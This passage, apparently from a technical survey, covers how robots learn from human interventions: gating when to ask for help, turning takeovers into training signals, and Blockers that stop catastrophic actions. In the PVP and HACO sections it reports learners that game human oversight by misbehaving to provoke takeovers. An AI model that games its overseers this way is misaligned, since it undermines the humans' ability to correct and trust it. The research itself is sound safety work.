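The participants found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more frustrating and mentally demanding than the other two. Hoque and colleagues suggest that three robots were too many to watch at once, and that SafeDAgger interrupted too often. The study is good evidence for robot-gated methods where human time is scarce. It is weaker evidence about safety, because jamming a ring against a simulated peg is harmless and the study mainly measured how many tasks were completed.

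### Missed and needless requests

A gate can fail to call the expert when the learner is about to make a mistake, or call when the learner would have managed alone. If a call always prevents a fall, it is worth making whenever the chance of a fall times the harm it would do exceeds the burden of a call. For example, if a fall is 1,000 times as bad as a needless call, the robot should call the expert whenever the chance of a fall is above 0.1%. No such ratio exists for a catastrophe, so the gate would have to call whenever a catastrophe could not be ruled out.

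ThriftyDAgger's thresholds do not reflect this comparison. With α = 0.01, the robot asks for help in roughly the worst 1% of states by each measure, whether 30% of all states are dangerous or none are. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the user set one of three rates instead: the share of the learner's bad actions on which the system asks for help (the sensitivity), the share of good actions it leaves alone, or a minimum success rate for robot and human together.

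To hold the sensitivity at 90%, the system must estimate how often the learner is wrong at each level of uncertainty. When the robot requests help, it shows the human its planned action, such as where to grasp an object, and the human accepts or rejects it. The system fits a curve to these answers and uses it to adjust the threshold. It can therefore learn from mistakes that the robot never carried out, which is a large advantage over a risk network that needs real failures. However, the robot must be able to wait for an answer, so the method suits picking and placing better than driving.

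The robot also asks for help at random, with probability p, because asking only when uncertain would leave its confident mistakes undiscovered. If the uncertainty threshold alone catches a share q of the bad actions, the threshold and random queries together catch q + p(1 − q). In one set of simulated tasks, Luijkx and colleagues used p = 0.2 and a target sensitivity of 90%, so the threshold had to catch 87.5%. The system maintained its target across these tasks. On the bridge, though, a sensitivity of 90% would still let one bad action in ten through.

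Needless requests waste the human's time and can also keep the learner from practising. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights, learning from reward, with a program as the expert. Their gate, like ThriftyDAgger's, calls the expert when either of two measures is high. The first is how much the networks in an ensemble disagree, and the second is how widely the worse outcomes of the intended action are spread. That spread can be large even at a familiar junction if a building hides the oncoming traffic. Once called, the expert drives for several steps, and then a cooldown period blocks new requests.

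In fairly dense traffic, the car succeeded in 67.0% of test drives after training without an expert. Advice for one step at a time left this almost unchanged, at 67.3%. With five steps of advice followed by five of cooldown, success rose to 73.5% when advice was available for half of the training, but fell to 64.2%, below the result with no expert, when it was available for three quarters. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the drop to overreliance on the expert. Their remedy, the cooldown, would be hard to accept on a real road, because the car cannot get help during it even if it is heading for a collision.

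### Progress, force and learned gates

Many newer robots use diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in stages. Diff-DAgger, by Lee, Kang and Kuo, uses the policy's training loss to decide when to call the human. It checks how well the network can remove noise from the action it proposes, and calls the human if the error is large. This method doesn't need an ensemble, but it still measures how unfamiliar the situation is. It is therefore likely to miss the narrow point and stop at the red landing.

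*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, October 2026) bases the decision on the robot's progress in the task instead. A pretrained model takes the video and the instruction, such as "stack the red block on the blue block", and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The expert takes over if the estimate drops sharply over the last 75 steps, as when the robot loses its grip on a block, or shows no upward trend over the last 225 steps, as when it keeps missing the block. This rule does not depend on the robot's policy, so nobody has to recalibrate it after each round of training.

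On four simulated tasks, this gate distinguished failed from successful runs better than any other method tested, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of run) of at least 96% at its best settings. The results on a real robot arm were mixed. The table gives the percentage of 20 attempts that each policy completed alone, before and after two rounds of training with takeovers.

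| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 65 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Put marker in cup | 20 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Move bread to bowl | 35 | 45 | 50 | 30 |
| Empty basket | 75 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

Reward-DAgger came first on two tasks, tied on one, and lost another by a single attempt. It was the only method that improved on every task. The older gates often interrupted runs that were going well.

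Li and colleagues also report the "return on human effort", which divides the success rate with help available by 1 plus the share of runs in which the human stepped in. Reward-DAgger usually scored highest. But a system that always succeeds and needs help in every run scores 0.5, while one that never gets help and fails 40% of the time scores 0.6. That ranking may be reasonable when a failure means dropped bread, but probably not when the robot could fall into a river.

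Reward-DAgger should do well on the red landing, since the robot keeps advancing and so the gate stays off, provided the paint does not distort the progress model's estimates. It may be useless at the narrow point, because the first drop in progress could be the fall itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gate reacts only once a failure shows, and that a robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the gate calls the human. They consider the gate unsuitable for high-risk settings and for failures that are hard to recover from.

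Force can reveal trouble sooner in tasks that involve contact. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, trained an arm to push plugs into sockets. The policy predicts the arm's next movements and the forces the arm should encounter, and a detector compares these with the measured forces 50 times a second. If the total difference exceeds a threshold, the arm stops and a human guides it through a correction. With the threshold set so that the detector caught every failure, an average of 98.8% of its alarms were real, compared with 73% to 76% for three other signals. The arm yields like a spring when it hits something, so a warning at first contact comes early enough. At the edge of a bridge, however, there may be no unusual force until the robot tips.

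Huang and colleagues also changed how the system uses corrections. They leave the original policy unchanged and train a second one to output a residual, a small adjustment that the system adds to each action. If the first policy steers 3 degrees left and the human would have steered 5, the residual is 2 degrees left. The training data also include normal states with a residual of zero, so the second policy learns to leave good actions alone. An abrupt takeover would put a jump in the data, so a program first reshapes the movement just before the takeover to lead smoothly into the human's correction.

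With 50 corrections per task, this method raised average success over two simulated and three real tasks to 77.2%, compared with 40.0% for fine-tuning the original policy on corrections and 31.6% for a version of HG-DAgger. It did much worse on one of the real tasks, inserting a USB plug in only 22% of attempts.

Switching control between learner and expert is difficult with fast-moving robots, because a sudden change of command can throw a walking robot off balance and a human handed control without warning responds late (Kobayashi, 2026). Kobayashi's method, *CubeDAgger*, therefore blends the expert's action with those of the learner's ensemble at every step, using weights that depend on a safety test. With 30 minutes of this shared control, a four-legged robot learned to scoop up balls with a net. But the human has to steer throughout, so the method doesn't save the human's time as robot-gated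 methods were designed to.

*UniIntervene++*, also from October 2026, makes the gate a learning agent. The gate chooses between the learner, a program that steers the arm back toward a successful demonstration, and a program that runs scripted movements such as reopening the gripper and grasping again. Its reward for each choice is the task reward collected while that controller runs, minus a penalty for calling either program and another for taking long. From these rewards, the gate learns which controller has the highest value in each situation. It must periodically leave the learner in control for a while, because otherwise it might never get evidence that the learner no longer needs help. While the arm learned to transfer a ring, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

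Across five real tasks, the trained policies succeeded 89.7% of the time. Humans controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% under the human-gated method of Luo and colleagues. However, some form of help was active on 56% of the steps, so the method mostly replaces human help with automated help. Someone also has to program the scripted movements for each task. Without these movements, the policies never succeeded in the two tasks tested.

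Someone still had to watch the learner, even though the human share was small. The gate learns from success at the task, with no separate penalty for danger, and it does not control the human override. Most human takeovers came early in training, when the learner was still entering unsafe states that the automated gate had not prevented.

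## What the learner takes from an intervention

A gate determines whether the human or the learner drives at each step, but the learner can learn different things from the same takeover. Suppose a road bends left and the learner steers straight, so the car drifts toward the right edge for five steps. At step 6 a human takes the wheel, steers left for three steps and hands back control. During those three steps the learner's network still outputs "straight", and the system records these outputs without executing them.

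Researchers have turned records like this into training data in four main ways.

| Reading | Steps used | Target | Assumption about the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 6–8 | Steer left | Steers well |
| Verdict | 1–8 | Steps 1–3 good enough, steps 4–5 bad, "left" best in steps 6–8 | Takes over promptly and consistently, and steers well |
| Value | 1–8 | In steps 6–8, a high value for "left" and a low one for "straight on"; other values follow from the next step's | Steers well |
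| Reward | 1–8 | −1 for step 5, 0 for all others | Takes over when the learner does badly |

### Copying the correction

HG-DAgger treats the human's actions as labels. With g(s) for the gate and a_h for the human's action, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, give its loss as the logarithmic loss on the human's steps alone, the average of

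−g(s) log π(a_h | s).

The copying loss covers only steps 6 to 8, not the learner's actions in steps 1 to 5. A policy that drifts to the edge and then steers sharply left therefore fits the data perfectly, and the human may have to take over again at the next bend. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem in a small constructed example with two states and two actions in each, which gives four possible policies. Two policies never enter the bad state and a third enters it and then copies the human's recovery, yet all three have a copying loss of zero. In the driving example, DAgger would avoid this problem by having the human label steps 1 to 5 as well.

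### Takeovers and silence as verdicts

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) also uses the timing of the takeover. The learner gives each action in each state a score Q(s, a), where higher is worse, and picks the action with the lowest score. A threshold B separates good enough from bad. The steps before a takeover are bad, and the earlier steps, during which the human kept quiet, are good enough. This leads to three penalties:

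- for a good-enough step, max(0, Q(s, a) − B);
- for a bad step, max(0, B − Q(s, a));
- for a human step, λ times the sum of max(0, Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a′)) over all other actions a′.

The number λ sets how much copying counts. With B = 0 and λ = 1, if "straight on" scores −0.4 at step 5, that step adds 0.4 to the loss, and training pushes the score up. Suppose that at step 6 "left" scores 0.2, "straight on" −0.1 and "right" 0.5. "Left" should have the lowest score, but "straight on" is lower by 0.3, so the penalty is 0.3. All three penalties, as written, are also zero if every score equals B, so an engineer would probably have to add a small margin.

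The number of learner steps marked as bad before each takeover is a setting. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15, because their car's controller planned 15 steps ahead and the bad state had usually been in its plan for that many steps. In the example, only steps 4 and 5 are marked as bad.

If the losses are convex, Follow-the-Leader gives the same kind of guarantee as it does for DAgger, with these penalties as the loss. The guarantee also holds without the copying penalty, so a human with only a stop button could train the learner to stay out of bad states.

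The real-world test used a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 223 steps of human control and EIL after 311, while plain cloning still collided after 1,680. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved from side to side. It scored 0.0217 on a measure of how abruptly the steering changed, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. HG-DAgger had trained almost entirely on recoveries, which are jerky, while EIL had also learned from the smooth stretches where the human didn't intervene.

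EIL depends heavily on the human's threshold for intervening. In simulation, an expert who stepped in at the slightest flaw had to supply more data, and one who rarely stepped in taught the learner very little. Spencer and colleagues also tried an expert program that judged similar-looking states very differently. With that expert, both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then levelled off. Even with a consistent human, EIL aims only for "good enough" behaviour. Once the good steps score below B, those penalties are zero and give the learner no reason to drive faster or more smoothly.

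### Values without a reward function

EIL judges each step separately. Value-based reinforcement learning connects the steps, because the value of an action depends on what comes after it. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used this connection without any reward function. In their method, HACO, a network estimates a value Q(s, a), where higher is now better. For the human's steps, training lowers

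Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h),

where a_n is the action that the learner proposed and the human overrode. For all steps, it also moves the value of the executed action toward the discounted value of the next one, plus a bonus for varied behaviour. This second part is temporal-difference learning with the reward left out.

It has an awkward side effect. A takeover leads to states where the human's actions have high values, so actions that provoke takeovers gain value too. HACO therefore charges a cost at the first step of each takeover, which is step 6 in the example:

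C = 1 − cos(angle between a_n and a_h).

Here each action is a vector of steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the two actions point the same way and 2 if they are opposite. A second network predicts the total future cost, and the policy maximises the value minus this prediction. A car trained without the cost drove straight toward the edge of the road and never reached its destination (see "How being overridden changes what an agent learns").

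A fixed cost of 1 per takeover also failed, and the trained car stayed where it started. Li and colleagues attribute this to the human's delay in taking over. The learner may already be correcting its mistake by then, and a fixed cost punishes the correction. The cosine cost is small in that case because the human's action and the learner's are similar.

With the full method, a person at a steering wheel supervised 30,000 steps in a driving simulator over about 50 minutes and drove for roughly 8,300 of those steps. The learner then reached its destination on 83% of test drives on unfamiliar roads. How the human intervened made a large difference. In a single run where the human took over less often but for longer stretches, the success rate was 40%.

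Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, dropped the separate cost and gave the values fixed targets. Their method, PVP, minimises

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

over the human's steps, and

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²

over all steps. Here a is the executed action, s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The fixed targets keep the values from growing without limit.

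In the example, "left" gets a value near 1 at step 6. With γ = 0.99, the target for "straight on" is then about 0.99 at step 5 and about 0.95 at step 1, so the drift gets a high target. The −1 applies only to the overridden proposals in steps 6 to 8. It may lower the value of "straight on" at step 5, depending on how the network generalises between similar states.

In the same simulator, with the human using a keyboard, the full method succeeded on 86% of test drives after 40,000 steps, but on only 22% without the second term. HG-DAgger succeeded on 4.5%. Adding the simulator's reward function to PVP did not improve its results. HACO succeeded on 14%, compared with 83% in its own paper, where the human used a steering wheel. Most of the human-in-the-loop baselines ran only once, so the gaps between methods are less certain than they look.

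PVP also uses a deterministic policy, because the human supervisors found random steering exhausting to watch and correct. In CARLA, another driving simulator, standard PVP succeeded on 73% of drives, while a version with a stochastic policy succeeded on 20%.

Peng, Liu and Zhou's PVP4Real adds the copying loss to PVP's values. It trains the policy to choose high-value actions and, on the human's steps, to match the human, which keeps the policy close to behaviour the human has shown. They tested the method on a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, with about 7 minutes of supervision per task and no prior training. Each experiment took less than 15 minutes, including computation.

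In a corridor, the delivery robot avoided static obstacles in 85% of 20 attempts and moving people in 90%. Behaviour cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving succeeded in 50% and 45%. The four-legged robot learned to follow a person and kept up in all 20 trials of a sharp turn that wasn't in its training, while the cloned policy failed every time. These results are impressive for so little data, but cloning was the only baseline on the real robots, so they don't show how much the value loss adds to copying the same corrections.

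### A penalty for each takeover

The seemingly simpler method of giving the learner a reward of +1 for the human's actions and −1 for the overridden ones fails, as Peng and colleagues explain in the PVP paper. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs to know which state followed an action, and nobody knows where an overridden action would have led, so the −1 rewards can't be used. With only the +1 rewards left, the learner does best by misbehaving until the human takes over. In a preliminary experiment, the learner learned nothing useful however much the human helped.

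Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, avoid this by penalising the step before the takeover, which the car did carry out:

r = −1 if the human takes over at the next step, and r = 0 otherwise.

In the example, only step 5 gets a penalty, but reinforcement learning carries its effect back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is worth −0.96 at step 1. If steering left at step 1 avoids the takeover, its value is 0, so the learner comes to prefer that action. The human's three steps also go into the training data, with a reward of 0, but the learner is not required to copy them.

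RLIF needs only the timing of the takeover to be informative, which matters when the human is better at spotting trouble than at fixing it. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that copied the driver would learn to make the emergency stop, when it would do better to avoid the situation.

Their simulated human has one policy for driving, π_exp, and a separate value function, Q_ref, for judging. The human takes over with a high probability, such as 95%, if

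Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,

and with a low one, such as 5%, otherwise. The margin δ is how much worse the learner's action has to look before the human reacts.

Luo and colleagues use this model to compare RLIF with DAgger. Let V* be the expected return of the best policy, V_exp that of the human's driving and V_ref that of the policy behind the human's judgement. RLIF's shortfall from the best policy is at most

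min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ),

where ε is the larger of the rates at which the final policy disagrees with the human's driving and with the reference policy. DAgger's bound has only V* − V_exp in place of the minimum, and its ε counts disagreement with the human's driving alone. Suppose the returns are 100 for the best policy, 60 for the human's driving and 90 for the reference policy, and the last term is 5 in both cases. The bound is then 15 for RLIF and 45 for DAgger. These are worst cases under idealised takeovers, so RLIF need not win in every actual task.

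The table shows average scores on three simulated control tasks, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. The first number in each row is roughly the human stand-in's score.

| Task | Stand-in | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Rotating a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker2d | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
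| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With a weak stand-in, HG-DAgger stayed near the stand-in's level on Walker2d and Hopper, while RLIF did about as well as with a strong one. RLIF's improvement depended on when the stand-in took over. On Walker2d with the weak stand-in, random takeovers cut its score from 103 to 19. However, the stand-ins that acted badly still judged well when to take over, which may overstate how well RLIF works. Luo and colleagues found that less accurate judgement led to worse policies. With a strong stand-in, copying its actions could also be enough. HG-DAgger reached 113 on Walker2d when the stand-in took over at random on 85% of steps.

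With a real person judging, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds.

### Takeovers as data for a task reward

RLIF's learner improves only at avoiding takeovers. If a separate reward defines the task, the learner can use the human's steps as additional data. HIL-SERL, the robot-arm system of Luo and colleagues from the opening section, works this way. Its reward comes from a classifier that detects from camera images when the task is complete. An engineer trains the classifier on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which take around five minutes to collect.

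The system stores past steps for training in two replay buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 complete human demonstrations, and the other holds the data from training. The human's correction, steps 6 to 8 in the car example, goes into both buffers, while the learner's own steps, 1 to 5, go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its data from each buffer. If the first holds 1,000 steps and the second 10,000, training uses each corrected step 11 times as often as one of the learner's own.

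The update is standard reinforcement learning. The value network minimises the average of

(Q(s, a) − [r + γQ(s′, a′)])²,

where the current policy chooses a′, and the policy maximises Q plus a bonus for randomness. A correction gets no value merely because a human made it. If it leads to success slowly, the learner can replace it with something faster, because later rewards are discounted.

Most of the imitation policies in the comparison had also learned from corrections. Luo and colleagues trained these policies with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of every task in the table.

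| Task | Training (hours) | Imitation success (%) | Imitation time (s) | HIL-SERL time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Grasp and insert USB plug | 2.5 | 26 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clip cable | 1.25 | 95 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit car dashboard | 2 | 41 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand over object | 2.5 | 79 | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit timing belt | 6 | 2 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Flip object in pan | 1 | 46 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

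A person can hardly correct a pan flip in mid-air, so the imitation policy for that task learned from 200 demonstrations instead of corrections. HIL-SERL used 30 demonstrations and no live corrections to learn another task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower.

The corrections mattered most on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, reinforcement learning mastered the pan task but succeeded in only 48% of attempts at the memory card and none at the dashboard. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed at all three. Luo and colleagues advise giving short, specific corrections, which worked better than long takeovers that finish the task. Long takeovers make the learner overestimate its prospects early in training.

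In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence worked with a robot that already knew many tasks. The robot ran a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model can copy corrections, but they argue that this is not enough, because taking over disrupts the robot's movement, even experts vary in how well they correct, and a correction rarely improves something as subtle as overall speed.

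Their method, RECAP, starts with a value network that predicts how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The network's estimate V is therefore −100 if the robot should finish in 100 steps. The advantage of an action measures whether the next N steps went better than expected:

A = (rewards over N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before).

If V falls from −100 to −110 while the car drifts for five steps, the advantage is −5 − 110 + 100 = −15. Five steps of ordinary progress would have raised V to −95, giving an advantage of 0.

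RECAP compares each action's advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the training example. The model learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, given this text. When deployed, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went with good outcomes. RECAP always labels the human's corrections positive, whatever the value network estimates, and uses the outcome to label the rest of the run. In the example, the drift is labelled negative and the three steps to the left are labelled positive.

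Training on data from the robots' own attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry. The final model made espresso for 13 hours straight. In a box-assembly task, each round consisted of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour dropped after the first round but had doubled after the second.

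Some of the improvement did not require human corrections. Two rounds without them increased successes per hour by 50% on folding T-shirts and shorts. In another test, the model at first often folded a shirt with its collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts each, also without corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. People still had to reset the scene and judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The results don't isolate what the corrections contributed, since the box task had them in every round and these two folding tasks had none.

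HIL-SERL has become a common baseline for newer systems. *UniIntervene++* keeps HIL-SERL's learner and both buffers, but stores the actions of its automated helpers alongside the human's corrections. In the *UniIntervene++* tests on five other tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded 83.7% of the time on average, so the perfect scores in the table don't carry over to every task and laboratory. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the value network around the human's actions and the actions close to them, to get more from each correction. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes such systems for using reinforcement learning for the entire task instead of splitting it into stages, and for not explicitly handling changes in what the cameras see.

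### Surpassing the human

A learner that copies the human perfectly is only as good as the human. In the driving experiments, methods that learn values from the human's actions did not exceed this limit either. HACO reached 83% success while the human reached 98%, and PVP reached 86% while the human reached 97%. The car trained with HACO also learned the human's caution. It drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down.

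RLIF and HIL-SERL have no such limit, and both produced policies that outperformed the people or programs correcting them, or policies that copied the same kind of corrections. But the reward determines what "better" means. RLIF gives a car no extra reward for improving on driving that the human tolerates. If the human misses a crash, the crash gets a reward of 0, the same as safe driving.

To do better than the human, a learner must try actions that the human has not shown it. Some of this exploration is useful for safety. When somebody forced the gripper open during a task, HIL-SERL's policies grasped the object again. Luo and colleagues attribute this recovery to what the robot had tried on its own. They report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, though a low-level controller limited the arm's movements. RECAP explores much less. It starts from a model that already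 acts sensibly and relies on the model's randomness and the human's corrections to find anything new.

In the driving experiments of the PVP comparison, learners under human supervision still crashed dozens of times during training. PVP crashed 77 times in 40,000 steps and HG-DAgger 56 times in 51,000, while TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method with no human present, crashed about 1,740 times in a million. Per thousand steps, there were 1.9 crashes for PVP, 1.1 for HG-DAgger and 1.7 for TD3, compared with 1.3 for the human driving alone. Comparing these rates is unfair to the human-supervised methods because TD3's rate includes many steps after it had learned to drive. Even so, most of the reduction in total crashes came from shorter training.

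## Blocking catastrophic actions

All the methods in the last section try to use human takeovers to improve the learner's actions. Blocking aims only to prevent catastrophic ones. On the bridge, the robot may zigzag, turn in circles or stand still, and the overseer steps in only when the next move would put it in the river. But blocking has to be more reliable than imitation. A clone that agrees with the expert in 99.9% of states is very good, but if an overseer catches 99.9% of attempted falls, the robot still falls once in every thousand attempts.

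### From a human to a Blocker

In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, when the human replaces a catastrophic action, the learner gets a penalty instead of the reward for the substitute. The system records each state, the proposed action, and whether the human blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker learns from this record to imitate the human's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on examples it wasn't trained on, it permanently replaces the human.

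Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how well the human must know the task. If the human's estimates of each action's value are off by at most β, the human can block any action that seems more than 2β worse than the one that seems best. The action that is actually best is always allowed, because its estimate is at most β too low and any rival's is at most β too high. Every action the human allows is at most 4β worse than the best. In their example of a grid with lava pits, an agent that falls in loses about 200 points, so the human can misjudge values by almost 50 points and still prevent every fall. The limit applies to each action separately, so smaller losses can still add up over a run.

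Saunders and colleagues tested the Blocker on three Atari games, defining certain outcomes as catastrophes. A human oversaw a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
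| Pong | Paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Move up | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own barriers | Same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | Learner chooses again | 0.0001 per frame (0.005 without oversight) |

The Blocker was first set to stop any action that looked even slightly suspicious, so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, and was then relaxed until the learner could make progress. Blocking did not seem to slow learning. The Pong Blocker also worked on other learners, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

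Road Runner was harder because it has more ways to die. An early Blocker worked well until the learner, after 16 million frames, reached states unlike those in the Blocker's training data. The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame but still left 100 deaths per million frames.

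### Why a penalty was not enough

They also tested whether the penalty was enough without blocking. At first, a human blocked the learner's catastrophic actions. Later, the learner only received penalties for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in a whole game. Catastrophes became much rarer in all three games, but their rate did not appear to approach zero.

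The explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on other data. "Catastrophic" here describes the forgetting, not its consequences. Once the Pong learner avoids the bottom of the screen, its new experience no longer includes the penalty for going there. Further training for other situations also changes what the network does near the bottom. Eventually the learner goes there again, takes the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named this cycle after Sisyphus, who had to push the same boulder uphill forever.

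To check this explanation, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a learner that had mastered Pong still attempted catastrophes while the Blocker was in place to stop them. The table shows attempts per game.

| How the learner picks actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

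The rate fell only when learning stopped. Always taking the most probable action did not lower it, which suggests that random choices were not the main cause. While the learner kept training, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

The Blocker does not forget in this way because its training ends before it takes over. Lipton and colleagues address the problem by training a second network to predict how likely a catastrophe is in the near future and penalizing the learner when the prediction is high. This can protect against forgetting, but the second network needs examples of catastrophes to learn from, so it does not by itself prevent the first ones.

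### The cost of training a Blocker

The time a human spends overseeing the learner is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per label, ρ the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and 120 attempts were enough. That comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

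After 200,000 frames, the Pong learner attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If attempts had been this rare from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. So the safer the learner, the longer a human must watch it to collect enough examples to train its overseer. A learner that attempts catastrophes often provides the examples sooner, but the human has to catch every attempt.

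A learner can also learn to avoid a catastrophe in one place before it has reached the others. In Space Invaders, the human blocked the learner from shooting the left barrier, so it stayed to the left of that barrier. For many games it never went under the other two barriers, and the Blocker got no examples from there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for these examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the learner in the centre or on the right. They could not do this for Montezuma's Revenge, where a learner might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with dangerous ledges. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a human would have to watch for two and a half years.

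People cannot label observations much faster than one every 0.1 seconds, so most proposals try to reduce ρ or N. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, trained a Blocker on data from a learner that plans with a model of its environment. In a small grid world with water to avoid, this Blocker was 89% accurate after 1,000 human-supervised steps, compared with 78% for one trained on a model-free learner's data. Both caught about 98% of the dangerous actions, averaged over four amounts of training data, so the improvement came from fewer needless blocks. Over all of training, the planning learner fell into the water 22 times with its Blocker and 100 times without it, while the model-free learner fell in 157 times with its Blocker and 188 times without it.

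In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) deliberately kept the learner attempting dangerous actions during the oversight phase. They withheld the penalty for catastrophes and sometimes started the learner next to the obstacle. Oversight then took about three hours for simple tasks and five for a simulated four-legged robot. This approach is harmless in a simulator, but on a real bridge it would mean putting an untrained robot next to the edge and relying on the human to stop it every time.

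### Catastrophes settled long before

Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that the overseer could avert at the last moment. A paddle about to enter the forbidden zone in Pong, for example, can still move up. But when the learner is about to lose a point, it may be too late to act, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier.

Xu and colleagues tested blocking in two versions of PuckWorld, a task in which a puck has to reach a target without touching an obstacle. The puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step in both. In the first version, it can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once. In the second, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed. Plain blocking worked in the first version but failed in the second, because by the time the next step was dangerous, the puck could no longer stop.

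Their own method, MBHI, uses a learned model of the environment to predict the next several states under the current policy. The Blocker estimates the probability of a catastrophe in each state. If any estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over and looks for actions that keep the puck away from danger. This nearly eliminated catastrophes in both versions. The human only had to label the obstacle, not judge when to brake. But someone has to decide how far ahead the system looks, and five steps would be too few for a puck that needs 13 to stop. Looking further ahead than necessary made little difference to safety and took more computing time.

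Latent safety filters do not need a fixed number of steps. They use a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short summary z and predicts how z will change. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure. The safety value, leaving out discounting, is

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max V(z′)),

where z′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the available actions. A state therefore counts as safe only if it is not a failure and some action leads to another safe state. If V is negative, a failure is inevitable even though nothing may have gone wrong yet. This is the case for a slow-braking puck that is heading straight for a wide obstacle at top speed, five steps away. The filter lets the robot's usual policy act as long as V stays above zero, and otherwise switches to a policy trained to avoid failure.

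*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains the value function and the avoidance policy entirely inside the world model, using labelled examples of failure, so it can cover failures that are hard to define with a formula. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user supply an image after training to specify what to forbid.

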